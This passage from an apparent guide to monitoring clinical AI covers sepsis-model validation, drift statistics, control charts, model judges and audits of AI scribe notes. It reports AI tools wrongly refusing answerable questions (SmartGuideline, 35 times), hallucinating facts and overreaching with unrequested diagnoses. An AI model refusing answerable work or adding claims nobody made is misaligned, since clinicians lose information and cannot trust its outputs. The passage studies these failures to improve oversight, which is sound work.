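The Epic Sepsis Model is the standard cautionary example, although people often present it as a case of drift. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The study measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model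 gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. The model's AUROC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

The Epic sepsis model was less accurate than claimed even though nothing had drifted. The data ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so the pandemic cannot explain the result. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A hospital that used the study months as its reference period for monitoring drift would have seen no change for as long as the model kept performing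 equally badly.

*Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a case of true drift, in which a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to a changed mix of patients. The paper covers the case in a single sentence and gives no figures.

Differences between sites can also be mistaken for drift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first Epic model's AUROC in external tests ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with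 an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But the score cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, even though every site had tuned the model to its own past patients. At those cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that takes its reference figures from the supplier or another hospital may therefore see apparent drift from the first day of use.

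For the example scribe, the hospital group could use the first eight weeks of its weekly audits as the reference period, and should then keep that period fixed. If staff compare each month only with the month before, a rise from 1% to 2% over half a year will appear only as a series of small changes.

### Inputs, predictions, outcomes and subgroups

A monitoring team can track a model's inputs, its predictions, or patient outcomes. Inputs and predictions are available immediately for every patient. Outcomes take days or years to appear, but only they show whether the model was right.

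Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested how much drift a hospital can detect without waiting for outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020, and built a model that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector compared the distribution of the model's outputs for one set of patients with the distribution for a reference set, and tested whether both could have come from the same population. It did not require data on which patients had died. To follow changes over time, they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time.

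It would have been hard to guess which changes would produce a shift. When two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one, the detector found no shift. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did produce shifts. After those changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and one of the two changes lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Staff working from a list of "important" equipment changes would have looked at the troponin replacement instead.

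The length of the window also mattered. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but the 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. The detector shows only that something has changed, so Subasri and colleagues still needed the death records to establish which shifts had done harm. The study was a simulation on old data, and they warn that settings such as the detection threshold need tuning for each task.

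Averages can hide differences between patient groups even before anything changes. In the same study, the starting AUROC ranged from 0.75 for patients in a category made up mainly of people receiving palliative care to 0.87 for those with infectious diseases. The MHRA encountered this problem in the AI Airlock with DeepX AI, a tool for sorting suspicious skin lesions. Acceptable overall performance could conceal a serious gap for darker or otherwise under-represented skin tones. Subgroup figures therefore belong in the plan from the start, although they take a lot of audit time, as the scribe example will show.

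### The population stability index

The population stability index is a common way to put a number on a change in inputs. Staff sort cases into categories and compare each category's share now with its share in the reference period:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the share of cases in category *i* in the reference period, *a*ᵢ is the share now, and the sum runs over all categories. Every term is zero or positive, so a rise in one category cannot cancel a fall in another. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change.

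Suppose that 80% of the scribe's consultations in the reference period were with native English speakers, 15% with people who spoke English as a second language and 5% through an interpreter. After the new clinic opens, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The three terms are 0.058, 0.104 and 0.035, and the index is about 0.20. That is a moderate change and a reason to review the notes from the new clinic, though the index does not measure whether those notes are any worse.

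The index can also miss changes that matter. If a small group of patients grows from 1% to 3% of the total, the index is only 0.02, although the scribe's performance on that group now affects three times as many people. It misses changes within a category, such as a new accent among the second-language speakers. It stays at zero if the supplier replaces the model but the patients remain the same. It also cannot detect concept drift, as in the earlier example of the messages about mild nausea.

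Small samples cause the opposite problem. With 50 consultations spread over ten categories, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 0.18, and the formula is undefined if a category is empty. The hospital group has 1,000 consultations a day and doesn't need an auditor to sort them, so it has no reason to use a small sample.

### The cumulative sum chart

The audit of notes measures errors directly, but it produces small, noisy numbers. Auditors read 200 notes a week against the recordings and expect to find two with important errors. Finding four in one week means very little, because that many or more turn up by chance about one week in seven. Finding four on average over several weeks is another matter. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the weekly excess until it is too large to put down to luck:

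*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ − *k*).

Here *X*ₜ is the number of faulty notes in week *t*, *S*ₜ is the running score, and *k* is the reference value, an allowance that staff subtract each week. The score starts at zero and never goes below it, because a negative score built up over good weeks would delay a later alarm. When the score reaches a threshold *h*, somebody investigates.

The reference value depends on the change the group most wants to catch. Here that is a doubling, from a normal rate of 2 to a bad rate of 4. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare and independent events, then a count of *X* is 2ˣ × e⁻² times as probable at the bad rate as at the normal one. The logarithm of that ratio is *X* ln 2 − 2. Dividing it by ln 2 gives *X* − 2 / ln 2, so

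*k* = (4 − 2) / ln 2 ≈ 2.9.

Three or more faulty notes in a week are thus evidence for the bad rate, and two or fewer against it. The group rounds *k* to 3 so that the score stays a whole number that anyone can update on paper.

Suppose the auditors find 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4 faulty notes in five successive weeks. The scores for those weeks are 0, 2, 1, 4 and 5. With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off in the fifth week, although no single count was very unusual.

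The average waiting times depend on the threshold. The table gives them for a chart that starts at zero with *k* = 3, on the same illustrative assumptions.

| Threshold *h* | Weeks to a false alarm, if the rate stays at 2 | Weeks to a true alarm, after the rate doubles to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 188 | 5.2 |
| 6 | about 410 | 6.2 |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about a week of delay and more than doubles the time between false alarms. A threshold of 5 is sensible for this group, with one wasted investigation about every three and a half years. A true alarm then takes five weeks on average, during which the scribe produces around 360 extra faulty drafts, and clinicians who miss one in four sign about 90 of them. About half of all doublings set off the alarm within four weeks, but roughly one in seven takes more than eight.

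The group's risk register uses a simpler rule that triggers a warning at 12 faulty drafts in four weeks and action at 16. If staff apply it once every four weeks, chance produces a warning in about one period in nine. The action limit gives a false alarm less than once in nine years, but a full four weeks at the doubled rate reaches it only 53% of the time. The chart is the better early signal, but the limit of 16 can stay as the point at which the owner must act, whatever the investigation has found so far.

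A chart tuned to detect a doubling in the rate of faulty notes is slow to detect smaller increases. If the rate rises by half, to three a week, the chart takes about 15 weeks on average to raise an alarm. The chart also depends heavily on a correct reference rate. Eight weeks of audits should find about 16 faulty notes, give or take four, so the group could easily record a rate of 2 a week when the true rate is 2.5. False alarms would then come about every 40 weeks, and staff who do not know why will probably conclude that the chart is oversensitive and stop responding to it.

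The formula above detects only increases. To catch unexpected improvements as well, the group would need a second chart that counts in the other direction.

Drift is hardest to detect in subgroups. If a tenth of consultations go through an interpreter and the error rate in those notes rises from 1% to 5%, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.4%. A separate chart for these notes would help, but an ordinary weekly sample contains just 20 of them, so even a doubling of their error rate would take about a year to show. Auditors can deliberately read more of these notes and then weight the results when they estimate the overall rate. Separate charts for every clinic and language would bring back the false alarms, because ten charts that each give one every 188 weeks on average will together give one about every 19 weeks.

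### Outcomes that arrive late

An auditor can compare a note with its recording the same week, but can rarely check a prediction that soon. The Toronto model predicted deaths over two weeks, and Subasri and colleagues allowed for further delays in collecting and reporting the results. If a tool predicts the course of a chronic disease, a new version of the software may replace it before the outcomes are known.

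In *ReclAIm*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2025) describe a prototype that monitors medical imaging models and retrains them when their performance declines. The prototype needs a correct diagnosis for every image, which they acknowledge is often late or missing in hospitals. They suggest that extracting diagnoses automatically from radiologists' reports might fill the gap, but then an extraction error would look like a model error.

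Staff therefore rely on substitute measures, which can mislead. For example, if a hospital tracks how much clinicians correct the scribe's drafts, a fall in corrections could mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them carefully.

### Outcomes that the alert itself has changed

When treatment prevents the deterioration that an alert predicted, the correct alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another ten who would. Its alerts are right 40% of the time, and it catches 40 of 50 cases, or 80%. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the expected deteriorations. The records now show 20 cases among the flagged patients and ten among the rest, so it appears that only 20% of the alerts were right and that the tool caught 67% of cases. The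 model has not changed, but a hospital relying on these figures might retrain or abandon a tool that is helping patients.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) used simulations to measure how treatment prompted by a tool's alerts distorts the tool's recorded accuracy. When the probability that a patient received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity (the share of cases caught) was off by about 40% of its true value, and the share of correct alerts by about 65%. The error grows as doctors trust the tool more and as the treatment works better. One measure, the proportion of unflagged patients who stay well, remains accurate provided that the tool influences care only through its alerts, because those patients' treatment is then unchanged.

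Each remedy has a drawback. A hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them, but once alerts are part of normal care, this denies those patients a warning that might help them. It could track overall death rates instead, but these also vary with the seasons, other changes in treatment and whether doctors act on the alerts. Adding "received treatment" as a model input can make the problem worse. Treated patients tend to be sicker, so the model learns to associate treatment with danger and predicts even more events that the treatment then prevents.

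Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the illustration, the records show 20 cases per 100 alerts and the treatment prevented another 20, so adding these back restores the true figure of 40. Their corrected estimates were close to the true values in all four simulated scenarios. However, calculating the number to add back requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, with no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, and nobody can fully verify that from hospital records. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, while the Epic sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

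The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. In their 2026 study of the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help create the case it predicted. The effect was probably small, because the researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version went live and every site had already been using alerts from the old one. But a hospital cannot assume that feedback always makes a tool look worse than it is.

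*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that few prognostic models account for the treatment they prompt, and that TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for such models, does not require authors to discuss it. The audit of scribe notes largely avoids this problem because later treatment does not change what someone said on the recording.

### A monitoring system at two NHS trusts

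FAMOS, a monitoring service from the company Newton's Tree, combines several of these methods. It tracks the images that go into a radiology tool, the findings that come out, and how often the human reader agrees with them. Each hospital processes its own patients' data and shares only summary figures. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at two NHS trusts with two commercial tools for reading chest X-rays. The study simulated live use with old X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, so no patient's care depended on it. Results appeared on the dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrived.

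To check the inputs, the system condensed each X-ray into 27 numbers and flagged images that lay unusually far from the rest. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust, and most of these had a real problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the count is little use for detecting drift, because the researchers had set the limit near the 90th percentile of those same images, and almost any collection would have yielded a similar share.

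Risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts tracked the tools' outputs, taking into account how likely each finding was for a patient of a given age and sex. The charts added up evidence that the odds of a tool reporting a finding had doubled or halved. Each limit was set so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated runs without any change would give a false alarm. The charts gave four signals. One tool reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two features of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest than expected.

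Those signals may well have been false alarms. The researchers ran a chart for every finding in both directions and did not adjust for the number of charts. With a 5% false-alarm rate per chart, 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average. Neither supplier updated its model during the study, and the researchers did not introduce a known fault to test whether the charts would detect it. The study therefore shows that hospitals can run such a system, but not how much drift it would catch.

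In the third part, four readers at each trust each judged 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months, accepting or rejecting the tool's findings. Their agreement with the tool stayed level at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to the study's statistical model, although no individual reader crossed the control limits. The regulator's earlier account, MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), describes this as over-reliance and lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience among the contributing factors. Luis and colleagues are rightly more cautious, because nobody had established the correct reading of each X-ray. The readers may have been growing complacent, or they may have learned when the tool was reliable.

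FAMOS kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late, so the input and output analyses cover only one site. A hospital should decide before launch how long to keep monitoring data, because a slow drift takes months to show and investigators will then want to look back at the period when it began.

### When a detectable change matters

Statistical tests can show whether a change is larger than chance would explain, but not whether it is large enough to hurt anyone. They can flag a harmless change or miss a harmful one.

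Two tools from the Airlock illustrate this, although both went through workshop scenarios, not live trials. Octopath examines tissue slides for cancer. Its makers presented a sensitivity of about 91%, with notable variation from week to week, which they attributed to changes in the patients. Some variation is unavoidable. If a laboratory sees 50 positive cases in a week, for example, a tool with a constant sensitivity of 91% will usually score between 83% and 99%. With 500 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 94%. A dip to 85% could therefore be noise in a small laboratory and a real decline in a large one. Confirming a decline would still not establish which cancers the tool missed or whether a pathologist would have found them anyway.

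Drift is hard to detect in Eye2Gene, which helps to identify inherited eye diseases. Few patients have these conditions, their outcomes may take years to appear, and genetic tests are often inconclusive. There may never be enough confirmed cases to set a tight statistical limit, and the MHRA concluded that statistically significant drift might not be clinically important. The sensible response is to spend less effort on significance tests and have specialists review individual errors.

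Large samples can trigger alarms over trivial changes. If the hospital group could check all 30,000 notes a month, it would easily detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.2%, or two more faulty drafts a day. The importance of that rise depends on the type of error. Two more misspelt drug names a day are only a nuisance if every pharmacist recognises them. But two tenfold dose errors in a month, after a year without any, should prompt an investigation the same day, even though they would barely move the chart.

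A fixed percentage threshold is a poor substitute for this judgement. The ReclAIm prototype retrained a model whenever any performance measure fell by more than 5%, which happened to eight of 18 models. For six of those eight, Tzanis and Klontzas had split the images at random rather than by date, so drift could not have caused the fall. A system that automatically responds to such differences will keep altering models without evidence of drift.

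*SMART*, a documentation scheme for clinical AI, includes an example plan with a quarterly review and a fresh validation if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence rises or falls by more than 10%. Putting these thresholds in writing is useful, but the plan would be stronger with the reason for choosing 0.72, the number of patients behind each quarterly figure, and a faster check for sudden failures, since a fault that begins the day after a review can continue for three months.

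The MHRA recommends that manufacturers justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds and monitor subgroups wherever their results matter clinically. The example scribe therefore has two rules. The first uses the chart, which counts all important errors and allows for some random variation. The second requires a review after a single error from a short list of those that could kill or seriously injure a patient, such as a tenfold dose or a missing allergy.

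### Investigating an alarm

An alarm on the chart does not identify a cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance has really declined, then looking for changes in the patients or in how staff measure things, and finally checking whether the definition of a correct answer has changed. That last change is easy to overlook. Hospitals define sepsis differently, for instance, and a model's apparent accuracy can fall when the hospital adopts a new definition, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

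With a scribe, it makes sense to check the auditors first, because they supply the correct answers and checking them is quick. If a stricter auditor joined the team in March, the count of faulty notes may rise that month even if the scribe has not changed. To test for this, two auditors can independently reread 50 notes from the reference period without seeing the old verdicts. If they find many more errors than the original audit did, the auditing standard has drifted and the group must correct the chart.

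If the verdicts hold up, the next step is to read the faulty notes. A typical alarm comes after about 20 of them, few enough for one person to review in a day. Staff can sort them by clinic, clinician, language, microphone, type of error and software version. If a clinic that supplies a tenth of all notes produced eight of the 20 faulty ones instead of the expected two, the investigation can start there. If the errors begin abruptly on the same date at every site, a version change is the most likely cause.

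Sometimes drift has several overlapping causes. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a sepsis alert that leads to earlier treatment, which changes patients' vital signs, the tests doctors order and the link between the two. How to measure each cause's contribution is an unsolved research problem, but a hospital can act without solving it. For example, a clinic with bad notes can go back to typing them while the investigation continues.

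Afterwards, staff reset the score to zero but leave the reference rate unchanged. They may want to raise it, especially when the cause is a lasting shift to a harder mix of patients. If the group does so without a decision from the hazard's owner, 2% becomes the accepted error rate, and the chart will not signal until that rate has doubled as well.

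## Checking the quality of generated text in daily use

A chart of faulty notes is only as reliable as the count behind it, and someone must first decide what makes a free-text note faulty. Two doctors who see the same patient will write different notes, and both may be good. Hospitals therefore combine several partial measures, any one of which can look acceptable while the notes get worse.

### Unsupported statements and groundedness

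An auditor checks a draft for unsupported statements by splitting it into separate claims and looking for each one in the source conversation or record. Groundedness is the share of claims that have support, so a note with 38 supported claims out of 40 scores 95%. Stanford's ChatEHR lets staff ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's unsupported claims into hallucinations and inaccuracies. A hallucination has no basis in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

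A fully grounded note can still be wrong if its source is wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through most often, eight times out of ten with one scribe and every time with the other. An auditor who relies on the interpreter's version will miss these errors.

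Generated text can also include true statements that the source doesn't support. Participants at an MHRA workshop discussed such statements, which a model draws from its general knowledge. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* calls them "faithfulness hallucinations" and describes them as especially difficult to identify. Checking them against a textbook won't reveal the problem, because they are correct, so the auditor has to compare them with the source.

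### Omissions and completeness

Groundedness does not measure omissions. A scribe could improve its score by writing less, and an empty note contains no unsupported statements. Completeness is the share of important facts in the source that appear in the draft. To measure it, a clinician has to list the important facts, preferably before reading the draft, and two clinicians will rarely produce the same list.

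Omissions are common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in the output of all six.

Omissions also take a lot of work to find. *CARE* (2026) describes an automatic layer that flags suspicious sentences for a person to check. To catch 83–95% of the known hallucinations, it flagged 8–24% of the summary sentences. To catch 89–92% of the known omissions, it had to flag 62–72% of the source sentences on three of five datasets, so a reviewer would have to reread most of the original.

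Measures against hallucinations can cause omissions. SmartGuideline, a tool tested in the AI Airlock, answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, but 35 times it wrongly replied that it lacked the information. The general GPT model used for comparison gave six answers with major hallucinations in 80 tests and never wrongly declined to answer. A hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed SmartGuideline's 35 errors.

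### Severity of error

Auditors also grade each error by the harm it could do. UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, asked 31 physicians piloting a scribe in 2024 to use a scale from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that an electrocardiogram recorded as an echocardiogram scored 2, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes scored 4. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes, and entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds.

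Omissions affected 64 notes and hallucinations 41, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. Nine hallucinations were graded as serious (4 or 5), compared with seven omissions.

These grades are subjective. A single physician rated each note, usually on the day of the visit and without a transcript to check it against. If a note left out a symptom that the physician had also forgotten, nobody would have counted the omission.

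### Edits and complaints

Software can easily count the edits to every note. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes untouched. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, which probably reflects their habits more than the quality of their drafts. The share of words changed also doesn't show how important the edits were. Correcting a dose from 10 mg to 1 mg changes 0.3% of the words in a 300-word note, while rewriting a sound paragraph for style may change a third of them.

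Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time to spot changes in how carefully physicians read. They are also comparing the supplier's edit figures with physicians' ratings. Until a hospital has made that comparison, a change in editing is a reason to read some notes but is not proof of anything on its own.

Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and report it. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and a third of it was negative. Griot's *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* reports that feedback on an AI assistant at a Belgian hospital fell once the assistant was in routine use. A cluster of complaints still deserves an investigation.

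### Published error rates

Published studies count errors in different units. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, cites one study by Asgari and colleagues and another by Williams and colleagues. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories, where each item has one right answer.

| Study | What was checked, and how | Result |
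|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 draft clinic notes, rated by the physicians who saw the patients | Omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, potentially serious errors in 5.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues, cited in *CuraView* | 12,999 sentences, annotated by clinicians | 1.47% hallucinated; omission rate of 3.45% |
| Williams and colleagues, cited in *CuraView* | Discharge narratives by models and by physicians | 2.91 errors per document for models, 1.82 for physicians |
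| Shah and colleagues | 719 record summaries, checked by a model judge | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | 2,160 data points, compared with a human scribe's record | 46 wrong (2%) |

The same product can look safe or alarming depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and the errors fall independently, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one. *Beyond human ears* warns that the studies behind the commonly quoted rates of 1–3% use different definitions, with some counting only factual inaccuracies and others including omissions.

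The UC Davis rate of potentially serious errors is about five times the illustrative 1% for the example hospital group, which is another reason to base thresholds on local audits. A hospital should also audit some notes that clinicians wrote without the scribe, because the physicians also made errors, averaging 1.82 per document.

### Model judges

Clinicians cannot audit 1,000 notes a day, so some hospitals use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Stanford's version splits a generated summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it retrieves up to 200 of the most similar record passages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the record passages support every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage, and a further prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

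If the search misses the relevant passage, a true statement will look like a hallucination. The method also starts from what the summary contains, so it cannot find omissions. Doctors found some when they gave feedback on 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries (Stanford University, 2026).

The judge's instructions can greatly change the hallucination rate it reports. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested a judge on notes from 100 consultations in which human annotators put the hallucination rate at 10.4%. The judge reported 35.2% under strictly literal criteria and 9.1% under criteria that allowed reasonable clinical inference. The second figure is close to the human one, but the judge and the annotators may have flagged different statements.

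Lenient criteria can also miss overreach by a scribe that should only take notes. The "likely angina" in the earlier example is a reasonable inference, but it is still overreach because nobody said it. A hospital should therefore have the judge check separately whether anyone said what the note records and whether it follows from what they said.

Before relying on a judge, the hospital has to compare the judge's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts on the same notes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported agreement with experts and found rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), a judge that rated the clinical impact of speech-recognition errors matched the clinicians' reference labels in 90% of 50 cases. It was least reliable on ambiguous cases.

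Agreement is a flattering measure when faults are rare. A judge that approved every note would agree with clinicians on 99% of the example group's notes and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. One study in the review had 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59.

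### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the example group's judge catches 80% of faulty notes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On an average day it flags eight of the ten faulty notes and 49.5 of the 990 sound ones. Of these 57.5 flags, which cover 5.75% of all notes, only about 14% are correct. The judge agrees with clinicians on 95% of notes, but its kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is 0.22.

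The share of flagged notes is therefore nearly six times the true error rate, but it can still give an early warning. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the share the judge flags rises from nearly 6% to 6.5%. With 7,000 notes a week, chance typically moves the share by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the rise could be visible within a week or two, whereas the group's control chart takes five weeks on average. However, a new note template that confuses the judge would cause a similar rise.

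If the group knows the judge's two error rates, it can estimate the true rate of faulty notes:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%.

This correction is sensitive to small changes in how often the judge flags sound notes. If that rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, the formula gives about 1.7%, even though the notes are no worse than before.

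A continuing sample read by clinicians is safer. The group's auditors already read 200 random notes a week, or 2,400 in 12 weeks. The judge will have passed about 2,262 of these and flagged 138. Suppose the auditors find five faulty notes among those it passed, or 0.22%. They also read 50 extra flagged notes a week, which brings the flagged notes they have read to 738, and find that 103 of them, or 14%, are faulty. The estimate for all notes is then

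5.75% × 14% + 94.25% × 0.22% = 0.8% + 0.2% = 1%.

The random sample alone would put the true rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%. Adding the flagged notes narrows the range to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

This calculation requires notes that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. If clinicians read only the flagged notes, they will miss a fifth of the errors, and the scribe will appear to improve if the judge gets worse at catching errors. Even five missed errors give only an imprecise estimate, since they are compatible with a catch rate of roughly 60% to 90%. The control chart should still use only the random notes, because the extra flagged ones would inflate the count.

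### A medication-review model on NHS records

Auditors should also read each note before they see the judge's verdict, because a model's answer can sway the person checking it. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They asked a language model to use the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside to identify medication problems and propose remedies. An expert clinician then reviewed the output for 277 patients, a sample chosen to include many with risky prescriptions.

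The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who did not. But it identified the problems fully and correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed the right remedy for 71 of those 121. Its output was entirely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). A monitoring team that recorded only whether the model flagged a problem would have reported 100% sensitivity.

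Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. More often, the model misjudged the patient's circumstances or how care works in practice. For example, a 56-year-old woman was taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets together. The model treated this as a duplicate and advised stopping one, although her doctors had combined them to reach a dose of 3.75 mg. A groundedness check would not catch this error, because both prescriptions are in the record. The study rated 92% of the failures as likely to cause no harm or mild harm if someone followed the advice, and one failure as potentially severe.

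The clinician saw the model's answers while reviewing the records. To estimate how much this influenced the review, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times per patient. It repeated an initial flag 96.4% of the time but an initial all-clear only 62.9% of the time. From this they calculated that the model should have agreed with an independent reviewer on at most 87.8% of patients. It agreed with the clinician on 95.7%, and they attribute the difference of about eight points to anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by an answer one has already seen.

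A model judge scored the repeated runs, and its scores varied only about a fifth as much as those of the medication model. The judge was therefore consistent, but its scores could still be wrong. The study used an open model and past records without free-text notes, so its figures are not error rates for a product in clinical use.

### What Stanford and Duke monitor

Stanford monitors whether ChatEHR runs properly, whether its output is correct and whether anyone acts on it. For seven automated tasks, such as identifying patients who may be suitable for hospice care, staff keep test records with answers approved by clinicians. They periodically extract some of these records again and compare them with the originals, which can reveal a fault in the data feed rather than the model. Clinicians' feedback on the hospice suggestions was 81% positive, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were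 referred to inpatient hospice care.

No fixed test set can cover the chat function, because users can ask anything. Stanford sorts the logged questions by type and runs its judge on the summaries from a 10% sample of conversations. The judge found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary from September to December 2025, compared with 2.49 during the pilot in July. This suggests stable performance on that measure, but the count does not include omissions, which could have increased.

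Duke University's health system in North Carolina has a similar tool called Scout, which cites the source of each claim. Users can save a prompt for reuse, and Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe how the required evidence increases with the number of users:

- A single user needs no further evidence but must check every output.
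- Up to about five users need a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases.
- About six to 20 users need at least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety.
- Approval for the whole health system requires continuing automated fact-checks, comparisons across cases and audits by a model judge. A person confirms the judge's findings before anyone reports them as fact.

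Matching the checks to the number of users is sensible, but the early thresholds are low. A prompt that fails a quarter of the time still has a 24% chance of succeeding in all five of five cases. If 1% of outputs contain a serious error, there is about a three in four chance that 30 runs will include none. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026, users had saved 752 prompts and run them 15,322 times, but only two prompts had completed approval for the whole health system.

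Other organisations rely on simpler checks. The medical group in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had clinicians audit randomly selected notes of their own. This takes few resources, but a clinician who overlooked an error when signing a note may well overlook it again.

### Monitoring shared capabilities

A hospital may use the same few models for hundreds of tasks and cannot audit each use thoroughly. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that monitoring each task separately relies on an assumption carried over from prediction models. A sepsis model learns one task from one population, so its performance declines as patients and outcomes diverge from the training data. A general language model did not learn to write discharge summaries for any particular population, so a change in patients does not inevitably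 make it worse. Its performance still varies with the prompt, the setting and how current its knowledge is.

They propose monitoring by capability. A capability is a general function that many tasks share, such as summarising, translating or extracting data. The procedure is outlined below.

1. The hospital records every use of a model and the capabilities that each use depends on.
2. It chooses measures for each capability, such as factual errors for summarising.
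3. Model judges and other automatic measures screen output frequently across all the tasks. People review the flagged cases and periodically check the judges.
4. When a pattern appears, staff find the cause, correct it, and test whether other tasks and related models have the same fault.

Very high-risk uses, such as recommending treatment without human review, keep their own monitoring as well.

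Kellogg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical example of three summarising tools that each occasionally leave out information. The combined reports are needed to see that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and one change then corrects all three tools. The paper analyses no data.

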